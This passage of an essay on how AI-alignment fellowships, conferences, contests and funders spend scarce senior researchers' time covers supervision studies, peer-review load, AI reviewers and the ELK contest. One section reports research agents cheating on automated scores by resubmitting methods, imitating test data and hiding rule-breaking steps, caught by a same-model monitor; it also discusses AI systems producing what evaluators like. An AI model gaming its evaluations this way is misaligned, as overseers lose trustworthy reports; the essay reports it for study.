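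The study therefore measures how much an advisor gets back from an hour of supervision when the student is a better match. A Chinese advisor and a Chinese student were about 17% more likely to publish together than other pairs, and wrote about one more joint paper. Borjas and colleagues also report that the advisors wrote more papers alone. But on their rounded figures, extra joint work with Chinese mathematicians is about as large as the whole gap between these advisors and the comparison group. The study supports letting mentors choose their own fellows, as streams at MATS do, but it doesn't show what a fellow who is a poor match would take away.

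The second row of the table comes closer to a test of displacement. Doctoral programmes had a fairly fixed number of places, so the newcomers crowded out some American students and left the other advisors in those departments with fewer students than they would otherwise have had. These advisors published less, whereas they should have published more if supervision mainly took time from research. One possible reason, which Borjas and colleagues suggest, is that departments give more committee and administrative work to people who have trouble finding students, in which case the freed hours never went to research. The drop in these advisors' total number of students was also small and statistically uncertain.

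The gains and losses roughly cancel out. An extra 1.7 papers for each of 219 advisors comes to about 370 a decade, while about 800 colleagues who each lost slightly more than half a paper would have lost over 400 in total. Borjas and colleagues call the two similar in magnitude, and in an earlier version of the paper they described the gains as "almost exactly offset". If surveyed, the advisors who got the new students would have been right to report a benefit, even though established advisors as a whole published no more than before. Similarly, a MATS mentor may be right that a fellow advanced their research, but the field gains less if that fellow would otherwise have helped somebody else.

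### Other evidence on supervisors

Borjas and colleagues also summarise a study by Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012), which found that when outside events raised the number of graduate students in a field at a university, professors and students together published more. But the combined count can rise even if supervision causes professors to publish less. If three extra students write two papers each and their professor writes four fewer, the total still goes up by two.

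How much an advisor gains from supervising students probably varies by field. Borjas and colleagues point out that graduate students in chemistry do most of the research in their advisor's laboratory, so an advisor with no students would struggle to produce anything. *On the shoulders of students* (2011) reviews evidence that advisors in the natural and medical sciences benefit from supervising students on projects related to their own research. Earlier studies did not find this in the social sciences and humanities, where students typically work alone. These are correlations, and a productive researcher may have more related projects to hand out. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it creates a dilemma for anyone designing a fellowship, because separate projects need the least coordination, as the comparison with Brooks's law showed, but also give the mentor the least help.

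More recent work mostly asks supervisors for their opinion or follows the students. *The Impact of Supervision on Research Quality*, from the UK Council for Graduate Education (UKCGE), draws on a 2024 survey that asked 5,174 doctoral supervisors at 141 British institutions whether supervising improves their own research. The council concludes that supervision contributes significantly to institutions' research output. The survey's sample is more than 200 times the size of that in MATS's mentor survey but has the same weakness, because the supervisors were judging their own work.

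*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) found that scientists trained in big groups were less likely to stay in science than those trained in small ones. But big-group trainees who stayed and set up their own groups tended to train more people and collect more citations each year. Big groups may give each trainee less of the leader's time, or attract a different mix of people. If time is the explanation, a mentor can't speed up the return on mentoring just by spreading the same hours over more fellows. In the repayment formula, halving the hours per fellow makes no difference if it also halves the share who become mentors.

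None of these studies estimates how much research an advisor loses per hour of supervision. Measuring that would require assigning different numbers of similar students to similar advisors. A fellowship programme could come fairly close by drawing lots when more mentors want an extra fellow than it can pay for. It could then count what each mentor publishes over the next two years, excluding papers written with the fellow. With 20 or 30 mentors a round, it would need several rounds to detect anything but a large effect.

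### How many hours peer review takes

The hours that go into peer review are easier to estimate. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe estimate in *A billion-dollar donation* (2021) that journal reviewers worldwide spent about 130 million hours on reviews in 2020. They started from the 4.7 million articles published that year and assumed that journals accept 55% of the manuscripts they send to reviewers, which implies that journals rejected another 3.8 million after review. They assumed three reviews for each accepted manuscript and two for each rejected one, for a total of 21.8 million reviews, and six hours per review.

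They convert this into nearly 15,000 years, which is misleading because it counts 24 hours a day, all year round. At 1,767 hours a year, the figure they use for American working time, it is about 74,000 working years.

Aczel and colleagues call the total an underestimate, mainly because no database covers every journal. But reviewers reported the six hours per review themselves, and people tend to overestimate how long they work. Second-round reviews also probably take less time than first-round ones. Other surveys gave five hours and eight and a half, which would put the total at 109 million or 185 million hours. The estimate is accurate enough to show the scale, but not to detect a 20% change from one year to the next.

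On the same assumptions, each published article accounts for about 28 hours of reviewing. Manuscripts that journals rejected took 35% of the total, or 46 million hours, but not all of that time can be attributed to weak work. Many rejected manuscripts go to another journal, where new reviewers start again, and Aczel and colleagues consider this duplication a major inefficiency. A sound paper reviewed by three journals in a row can easily take more hours than a bad one whose author gives up after the first rejection.

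Junior researchers also do some of this reviewing. Aczel and colleagues assume that junior and senior researchers do equal shares, so they price an American reviewer's hour at $69, based on the average of a postdoc's and a full professor's salary. MATS's mentors value an hour of their own time at $690. Most of that tenfold gap probably comes from the method, since the first figure is based on what employers pay for an hour and the second on what the hour is worth to the researcher.

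### More papers, and less experienced reviewers

The reviewing load has grown since 2020, especially in computer science. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The organisers recruited over 28,000 people to review papers and oversee the process, nearly three times as many as for 2025, so submissions per committee member fell from roughly 1.6 to 1.1. Biswas and colleagues say that growth on this scale forces organisers to recruit from a wider and potentially less experienced pool. These figures suggest that the doubling in submissions lowered the average experience of AAAI's reviewers more than it increased their individual workloads.

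Other conferences have passed more of the growth on to each reviewer. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, report that submissions to the main track of ASE, a leading software engineering conference, rose from 408 in 2020 to 1,136 in 2025. The committee grew more slowly, from 148 to 326 members, so the average load rose from 8.27 papers to 10.45. At six hours a paper, each member spends about 13 more hours a year reviewing for ASE, and many people review for several conferences.

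Organization Science, a management journal, received 42% more submissions after ChatGPT's release, according to a study of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews by Gartenberg and colleagues (2026). *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI and publishing, describes the study. Much of the increase was in manuscripts that a commercial detector scored as heavily AI-assisted. The study covers only one journal and can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes since 2022. Another study in the survey estimates that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT's release and by 59% a year after it.

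The growth started before AI tools, so they don't fully explain it. In *Position*, a paper arguing that AI conferences are unsustainable, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) find that in a decade the number of academic staff in AI nearly doubled and annual papers per person more than doubled, to over 4.5.

The effect on reviewing load depends on whether submissions are growing because there are more researchers or because each researcher writes more papers. A new researcher who submits a paper can also review one. The usual rule of thumb, which Parra and colleagues cite, is to review as much as you are reviewed, or three reviews for each paper you submit. If everyone followed it, growth in the number of researchers would leave the load per person unchanged. But when each researcher writes more papers, the same people have more to review. The best-known estimate of how AI affects individual output,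 from 2.1 million preprints, is that authors who started using AI produced 36 to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. Wang and colleagues report a serious objection, which is that the study dates an author's adoption of AI from the first paper that a detector flags, so people whose output is already rising are more likely to count as adopters. Simulations in which AI had no effect produced similar increases.

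### Whether the added papers and reviews are worse

These submission counts don't measure the quality of the extra papers. AI-assisted papers aren't necessarily weak, and in the preprint study the estimated gains were particularly large for some researchers who find writing in English harder. The evidence of poor quality comes from narrower cases. Researchers judged 411 (12%) of 3,465 biomedical papers based on one large American health survey to be effectively redundant. In a separate demonstration, they produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, and all three scored too low on similarity checks to raise a warning.

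One fully automated research system produced 166 complete papers. Of these, 140 received a total of 282 reviews, with an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's. Only 11% of the reviewed papers averaged six or more, which is roughly where acceptance begins. If each review had taken an expert six hours, finding these 16 borderline papers would have taken about 1,700 hours, or over 100 hours per paper. This is an extreme case, and people who write with AI's help surely do better.

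There is even less evidence about whether reviews have got worse. The ICLR study also estimated, from 18,787 submissions, that acceptance now predicts a paper's later citations less well than it did. Its proposed explanations are that each paper gets less attention and that good prose no longer distinguishes careful authors from careless ones. The second is close to what happens to Achim's editor in *The Verification Bottleneck*. But the change could also have happened without reviews getting worse, because citations partly follow fashion and may be harder to predict when there are many more papers.

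Parra and colleagues worry that overload leads to hurried reviews, but their evidence is mostly a colleague's LinkedIn post and an analysis that classed over 15,000 ICLR reviews as entirely AI-written. The only firm figure they cite on effort is that 88% of reviewers spend more than two hours on a journal paper, which doesn't show whether that time is falling.

Parra and colleagues also describe a benefit of reviewing that total hours don't measure. Since 2021, a conference on mining software repositories has assigned each paper to two regular reviewers and one early-career researcher, who sees how the other two judge it and can get feedback on their own review. Reviewing is partly training for the early-career researcher, so a review that would waste a senior researcher's afternoon can be decent practice for someone still learning to tell a weak paper from a strong one.

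### Attention in crowded fields

Weak papers might do harm even when nobody reviews them carefully. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans argue that readers who face more papers than they can absorb struggle to take in unfamiliar ideas and fall back on work they already know. They also argue that a good new idea has trouble getting attention when so many others compete with it. In support, they find that as a field publishes more papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already well cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changes less.

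If this is right, h in the net-value formula is too narrow a measure, because a weak project also makes everyone else's work slightly harder to notice. A senior researcher who skips a post after two sentences loses only a few seconds, but after a hundred such posts may stop opening posts by unknown authors.

The citation pattern is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people can cite a paper without reading it. Researchers who train a neural network cite the standard training method even if they haven't opened the paper in years, so its citations grow as more people use the method. Large fields also tend to be older and better funded, and may have a stable canon because some of their early work was right. And hardly anyone tries to follow a whole field, so if a growing field splits into specialities about as large as the old ones, each reader may have no more papers to follow than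 before.

Alignment is also tiny compared with the fields where crowding would be expected to matter. The mechanism may still apply to a few dozen senior people whom everybody wants as readers, but citation patterns in large sciences are not evidence about them.

### What carries over to alignment

Much alignment research never goes to a journal or conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers posting much of their work on preprint servers and forums, partly because they think there isn't time to wait. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities give him for not publishing in the usual places. Some say everyone they want to talk to already works with them, and others say they don't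 know how to write machine-learning papers or are too busy.

Posting work on a forum reduces the effort spent on review, because nobody has to find three reviewers or start again after a rejection. But Aczel and colleagues estimate that journal editors reject about 45% of submissions without sending them to reviewers, and on a forum each reader has to do that sorting alone. Authors may also miss existing work. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent known methods. A reviewer from natural language processing might have caught the duplication in an hour, but only after the newcomer had done the project.

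When fellows submit to a conference, most of the reviewers work outside alignment. Alignment researchers may have to review other people's papers in exchange, for up to 18 hours per submission under the three-for-one rule, but a fellow can do some of that. Even if alignment researchers did all 28 hours of reviewing for a typical journal article, and senior people did half of it, that would be 14 senior hours. Mentoring, including the extension, took an estimated 115 to 150 hours per MATS paper. So reviewing finished work takes up a minor part of the attention that alignment projects need, even if the crisis at AI conferences gets worse.

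The findings on supervision are harder to apply to alignment mentoring. A fellowship lasts ten or twelve weeks, against a median of about six years for the mathematics doctorates, so a poor match takes far fewer hours of the mentor's time. But the mathematicians benefited from supervising through joint papers, which take time to appear. A mentor at MATS has to teach the fellow the basics of the project in the first few weeks and may lose them just as they become useful. That may be one reason why the winter 2023-24 programme helped mentors' own research less than many of them had hoped. The 11% gain in Borjas's study is therefore weak evidence that alignment mentors gain more than they lose, at least with fellows who leave after the main programme. The comparison is fairer for fellows who stay six months or a year.

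Senior alignment researchers can also refuse to mentor or limit how many fellows they take, and those whose research would suffer most will presumably do so more often. Mentoring should therefore displace less research on average than it would if programmes assigned fellows to everyone equally. But each hour of mentoring may displace more research for an alignment researcher than for a professor, because a researcher at a non-profit with few administrative duties could spend that hour on an experiment, while a professor might spend it on a committee.

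Declining also does less to protect researchers' time from applications, the part of review that has grown most in alignment. Transformer puts the rise in MATS applications at roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS's own counts show a fivefold rise over a shorter period, from 429 for winter 2023-24 to 2,203 for summer 2026. A mentor who agrees to take two fellows has in effect agreed to choose them, and the number of applicants doesn't depend on how many places the mentor offers. A conference can ask its authors to review each other's papers, as AAAI in effect did when it tripled its committee, but a fellowship can hardly ask applicants to judge their rivals. Extra applications therefore mean more reading for the same number of reviewers.

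## Trials of research managers and AI reviewers as substitutes

Senior researchers take years to train, so programmes and conferences have looked for substitutes to do part of their work. MATS hired research managers to take over some of what mentors do between meetings. The AAAI and ICLR conferences gave their reviewers help from AI systems. Some researchers have let AI agents carry out whole projects, which somebody then has to judge.

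### Perez's weekly reports

Before it had research managers, MATS offered its fellows a coaching service called Scholar Support. Fellows could book sessions on planning, productivity or careers, and the coaches didn't usually meet the mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain this arrangement in a review of the summer 2023 programme. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week to talk, mostly about technical matters. Fellows also had a motive to hide problems from mentors, whose opinions affected whether they could stay on, so the coaches kept the sessions confidential. Of the 60 fellows, 49 used the service, but ten of them used half the hours.

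In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and the mentor Ethan Perez tried a different arrangement with Perez's fellows, who were then in the extension. MATS staff held a compulsory weekly meeting with each fellow. They asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether the fellow needed more computing power or had feedback for Perez. They summarized the answers in a weekly report for him. Because one person talked to every fellow in the stream, that person could also notice shared problems that separate coaches might have missed.

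The published evidence from the pilot is the opinion of one mentor, Perez, who praised these notes and wished they had started sooner. MATS was convinced, though, and made research managers its main form of support in winter 2023-24. The survey figures come from that later programme.

### Who gained the hours

Rocket and colleagues asked mentors and fellows what the research managers had done for them over the ten weeks.

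| | Mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productive hours, median | 4 | 10 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 8.9 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, total | 130 | 1,200 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Grant that would have been worth as much, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The median mentor gained four hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. That is about 5% of the 82 to 95 hours that the average mentor spent with fellows that winter. Fellows gained nine times as many hours in total as mentors did, which suggests that the service mostly helped fellows.

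The four-hour and 10% figures don't agree well. MATS regarded the two questions as nearly the same, but 10% of ten working weeks is about 40 hours. Mentors may have been thinking only of their work for MATS, in which case 10% would be eight or nine hours. Or the managers may have made the mentors' existing hours more useful without adding many new ones. So few mentors answered that the figures need not agree closely.

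MATS also asked mentors whether they would have given fellows this extra time themselves without research managers. 57% said probably not, 36% said probably and 7% said almost certainly, which fits eight, five and one out of 14 mentors. The eight who would probably not have given the time didn't save any, but their fellows got help that nobody would otherwise have provided. In the net-value formula, a research manager lowers h only when an hour of the manager's time replaces an hour of the mentor's. Otherwise the manager raises R and T, which is useful but doesn't free the mentor to do research.

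A research manager can even add to a mentor's work. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on feedback from fellows. For a mentor with three fellows, replacing a weekly one-hour group meeting with one-hour individual meetings would add two hours a week. Mentors may also spend any time they save on more fellows, because MATS expects research managers to enable each mentor to supervise more fellows once funding allows.

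MATS doesn't report how many hours the managers worked. If a manager spends half an hour a week meeting each fellow and another half hour on notes, a stream of three fellows takes 30 hours over the programme. Spending that time to save four mentor hours is worthwhile only if a mentor's hour is worth more than seven of a manager's, but the case is much stronger when the fellows' gains are included. Mentors and fellows together valued the service at about $184,000, enough to pay six managers $3,000 a week for ten weeks. However, they gave these values in answer to a hypothetical question about grants, without having to pay.

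Managers would help most with weak projects by noticing trouble early, before the mentor has put in many more hours. The weekly report makes that easier, but it also removes some of the privacy that Scholar Support offered. MATS planned to pass information on with the fellow's consent, and a fellow whose project is failing has a reason to withhold consent. Recognising that a project is failing also takes some research judgement, and 40% of mentors who had a manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Managers with much more experience would be harder to find and might be more useful as mentors.

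MATS had no control group. Some mentors had no research manager, but MATS didn't choose them at random, and it relied on participants' own estimates of what would have happened otherwise. It could learn more by assigning managers to a random half of its new streams and having all mentors log their hours.

### AI reviews at AAAI

AAAI ran a much larger pilot at its 2026 conference. Biswas and colleagues built a system that wrote one review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

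The organisers labelled the AI reviews clearly and left scores and recommendations out of them. The AI replaced no human reviewers, and each paper had at least two in the first phase.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 voluntary survey responses. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

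Biswas and colleagues don't report how long anyone spent reviewing. The pilot probably added to reviewing time, since people also had to read the AI review, which they complained was too long. If two reviewers and two more senior committee members each spent ten minutes on every AI review, the total was about 15,000 hours. If a human review takes six hours, replacing one per paper with the AI review would have saved about 138,000 hours. The organisers didn't test that, so nobody knows how it would have affected decisions. The language model that screens MATS applications saves mentors time because they never see most of the applications it rejects.

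The system was also weakest at judging significance, which is what conferences most need senior people for. When Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers, the AI caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI was poor at judging novelty, significance and impact. A senior researcher deciding whether a newcomer's project is worth pursuing mainly needs that sort of judgement, and could already leave much of the error-checking to someone more junior.

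### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR

Every paper at AAAI got an AI review, so there was no control group. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that ICLR ran in 2025, in which the AI commented on human reviews rather than writing its own. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the AI could send private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore them.

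The organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. That put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received feedback |
| Average growth in the review | 7 words | 21 words |
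| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that received no feedback, mostly because the AI judged them good enough already. Even if no reviewer revised any of those, the rate for the whole group would be 22%, more than twice the control group's. The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. Zou and Thakkar say in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that this fits the tool's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against a paper.

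The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose the 100 from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average benefit was smaller.

The trial didn't measure reviewers' time either, but reviews, authors' replies and reviewers' answers all got longer. If reading the feedback took three minutes and revising a review took fifteen, the tool added about 2,200 hours, or seven minutes for each review that received feedback. That is little extra time for a clearer review when a review takes six hours, but it would slightly worsen a conference's existing shortage of reviewers.

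Experienced reviewers may get the least from this sort of help. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. Those with more reviewing experience were less likely to revise their reviews. The correlation was modest (−0.30) and the only significant one of several tested, so it could be chance. Only five people in the sample were at doctoral level or above and no longer students. But the interviews suggest why the pattern might be real. Reviewers felt they had finished the hard part by the time the feedback came, and they wanted help with reading the paper and finding earlier work on the same idea.

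Help at that stage might save more time, but in an earlier experiment that Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe, reviewers who used ChatGPT while they worked took just as long overall. They found it easier to summarise papers and phrase their judgements, but they had to spend time checking its output.

### Two papers by AI agents

Judging research done by an AI agent can take more expert time than judging a newcomer's work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and more for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

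The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They objected to poorly justified choices of data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. A second attempt at one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models.

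The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because such grading takes experts days. If "days" means two working days, each paper took 16 hours of an expert's time. By comparison, a MATS fellow got 20 to 30 hours of mentoring in winter 2023-24, but the fellow also learned something. For an agent's failed project, T is close to zero unless the people running it learn from the failure.

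Screening by AI reviewers might have saved the experts' time. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents' self-review never accepted a draft. The AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. If the experts had read only what an AI reviewer accepted, they would have correctly skipped both papers. Because both papers were bad, this result doesn't show how many good papers the same rule would reject.

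### Automatic scoring where success is measurable

Experts don't need to grade each result if a computer can score it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this approach at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of AI models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and got a score before trying again.

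The score depends on how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each benchmark, or standard test:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests, which favours improvement on all of them. With two tests, closing half the gap on each gives 0.5, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only 0.3. Separate tests disqualified methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

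For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability tests. The human researchers had worked in AI safety for only 2.5 years on average, so many were probably not yet senior.

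An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models. Neither figure includes the expert time spent choosing and validating the benchmarks and writing the rules. That work happens once, however many methods the agents try. If it took a hypothetical 200 hours for one fault and the agents tried 150 methods, it would come to 80 minutes of expert time per method.

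Somebody also has to check for cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI monitors to read the agents' code before each run, and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a step that broke the rules. A person who spent 15 minutes on each run would have needed 400 hours. The monitor that approved the code was the same model as the agents, so it may miss some of the same problems they do, and the 2.4% includes only detected cheating.

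### Work that is hard to evaluate

Much alignment research has no such score. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" work has a clear measure to improve, as with the ten faults. Normal science needs more judgement, such as whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. Conceptual research includes work on threat models, overall strategy and the nature of agency, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

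Carlsmith argues that people have a fairly good record of judging normal science but a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for a long time. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human work is good, so a second expert's opinion may not settle whether an AI's conceptual work is good. A mentor also has reason to believe that a fellow is honestly trying to do good research, whereas an AI system may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators like. Evaluators of AI work therefore have to rely more on the work itself, which takes longer to check.

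*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes what could go wrong if the checking fails.

This 2026 paper describes the danger that research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and so mislead developers into believing they have made a system safe. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. More of senior researchers' time would help only if they could find the errors by looking longer, and on some problems perhaps they couldn't.

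Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks that much useful alignment research is empirical, and that AI systems that did it well could test ways of evaluating the rest. They might run experiments on whether people judge difficult work better after hearing two AI systems debate it. He is cautiously optimistic that the field can automate alignment research at the level of top human experts without first making major conceptual advances. People who think only conceptual work matters will find this less reassuring. Anyone who shares the worry in *The Field of AI Alignment* that researchers choose problems because they are easy to work on could also object that automatic scoring would help with those problems without directing researchers to others.

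This creates a trade-off for programmes choosing projects for newcomers. A project to improve a model's score on a known fault takes little senior time to judge, but an agent may soon be able to do it for a few dollars an hour, and the main reason to run it would then be to train the newcomer. A conceptual project is harder to hand to an agent, but it is also where a newcomer most needs a senior researcher to judge whether the idea is any good.

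## How contests, funders and forums limit what reaches senior readers

A fellowship can turn most applicants away before a senior researcher reads their work, but contests, funders and forums often let anyone submit. Some of them also ask for conceptual work, which takes an expert to judge, so they need rules to limit how much experts have to read.

### A contest with two researchers and 197 entries

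In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. For example, if a system guarding a diamond knows that a thief has taken it, the system should report the theft even if a hacked camera still shows the diamond in place.

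Holden Karnofsky, who was on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find potential hires. ARC had two research staff at the time and wanted to hire one or two more, according to its post *ARC is hiring*.

The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* list nine features that make the problem hard. Entrants had to submit a proposal that would work in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible. A proposal that didn't solve the problem still earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

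ARC wanted training to produce a "direct translator", which answers from the system's own model of the world. Its main worry was that training would instead produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera. Some entrants suggested rewarding answers that vary a lot, because the simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or the camera shows a false picture of it. But a simulator can vary its answers by picking at random among the situations that fit the picture. ARC had already published this objection, so the best entries of this type received only an honourable mention.

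Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task. A simulator can defeat this by hiding a code in its choice of words. The better versions restricted the wording and checked that answers were consistent with each other. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that the simulator could hide its code in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption, so it awarded those versions prizes.

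This rule saves time because a reader can first check whether a known objection applies. ARC could also post a new counterexample during the contest, which later entries had to address.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its ELK contest. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that only 30 of them arrived before mid-January, so about 167 came in the last month. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 top prize, which required an idea that was new to ARC and either very promising or impossible to break without another new idea.

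ARC's post on the results doesn't give the hours spent reading. If ARC's two researchers split the reading and took an hour per entry, each spent two and a half weeks on it. At three hours per entry, each spent more than seven weeks. MATS's mentors valued their time at $690 an hour. At that rate, spending two hours on each entry would have cost as much as the prizes. A year later, a curator at LessWrong, a public forum where many alignment researchers post, guessed that hundreds of hours had gone into encouraging solutions.

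The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It said it was sure it had made plenty of mistakes but had no time to correct them. It warned entrants that not winning a prize was an unreliable sign of a proposal's worth.

### What ARC got for its reading

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained arguments or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entrants' ideas overlapped more than ARC had expected. The LessWrong curator didn't know of any entry that ARC had found both new and extremely promising.

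Many entries took similar approaches, which made it easier to reply. In its post, ARC grouped about 90% of the entries under 16 headings and explained under each one why the approach fails, so each explanation covered about 11 entries on average. Writing to those 177 entrants individually, at 20 minutes each, would have taken 59 hours.

Discussion continued in the comments on the post. One contestant argued that ARC had put one of their proposals in the wrong category and that no known counterexample defeated it. An organiser replied that it was in a different category, then admitted misremembering it. After several long messages, the organiser realised that they had been looking at the contestant's second proposal while the contestant was defending the fifth. The organiser ended up thinking the approach was more promising than some similar ones and had only a rough idea of how to break it.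 Another entrant posted a proposal to find out what was wrong with it.

The exchange suggests that reading a conceptual proposal once may not be enough even to understand it, and that ARC may have missed something in other entries whose authors didn't argue. The contestant had already won a prize for a different proposal, which gave them some standing to insist.

ARC's post doesn't mention any hires either. One good researcher whom ARC would not otherwise have found would make up for 400 hours of reading in about three months of full-time work. A critic of ARC's research later wrote that ELK had strongly influenced how a new group of researchers approached alignment, partly because of the contest. The contest's value probably came more from recruitment and training than from the proposals. That fits ARC's stated purpose, which was partly to help people understand the problem well enough to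 contribute. ARC also paid for good ideas it already knew.

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes an earlier, smaller contest that drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries over its four rounds and made 17 awards. It names two bottlenecks, the organisers' time and a lack of prestige. In a discussion of the prize, someone suggested paying beginners a flat subsidy for study and mentoring instead. That would attract more beginners, but mentoring them could easily take more hours than judging entries.

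### A few dozen grantmakers

Funders have a similar problem with larger sums. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in the field. If all the grantmakers together gave out $300 million a year, each would be responsible for an average of $5 million to $10 million.

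Jake Mendel, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, says that when the organization isn't doing something people want, there is a good chance that nobody there has had the capacity to think about it. The Long-Term Future Fund was significantly short of capacity in 2023, according to a post by Asya Bergal that Zurek cites. Its managers also left quickly, so it presumably had to keep training new ones. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports similar shortages at other major funders and predicts that the field will need dozens more grantmakers.

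Funders are trying to hire more grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy went from four to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same time. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, reports that the organization extended a job application deadline because too few people had applied.

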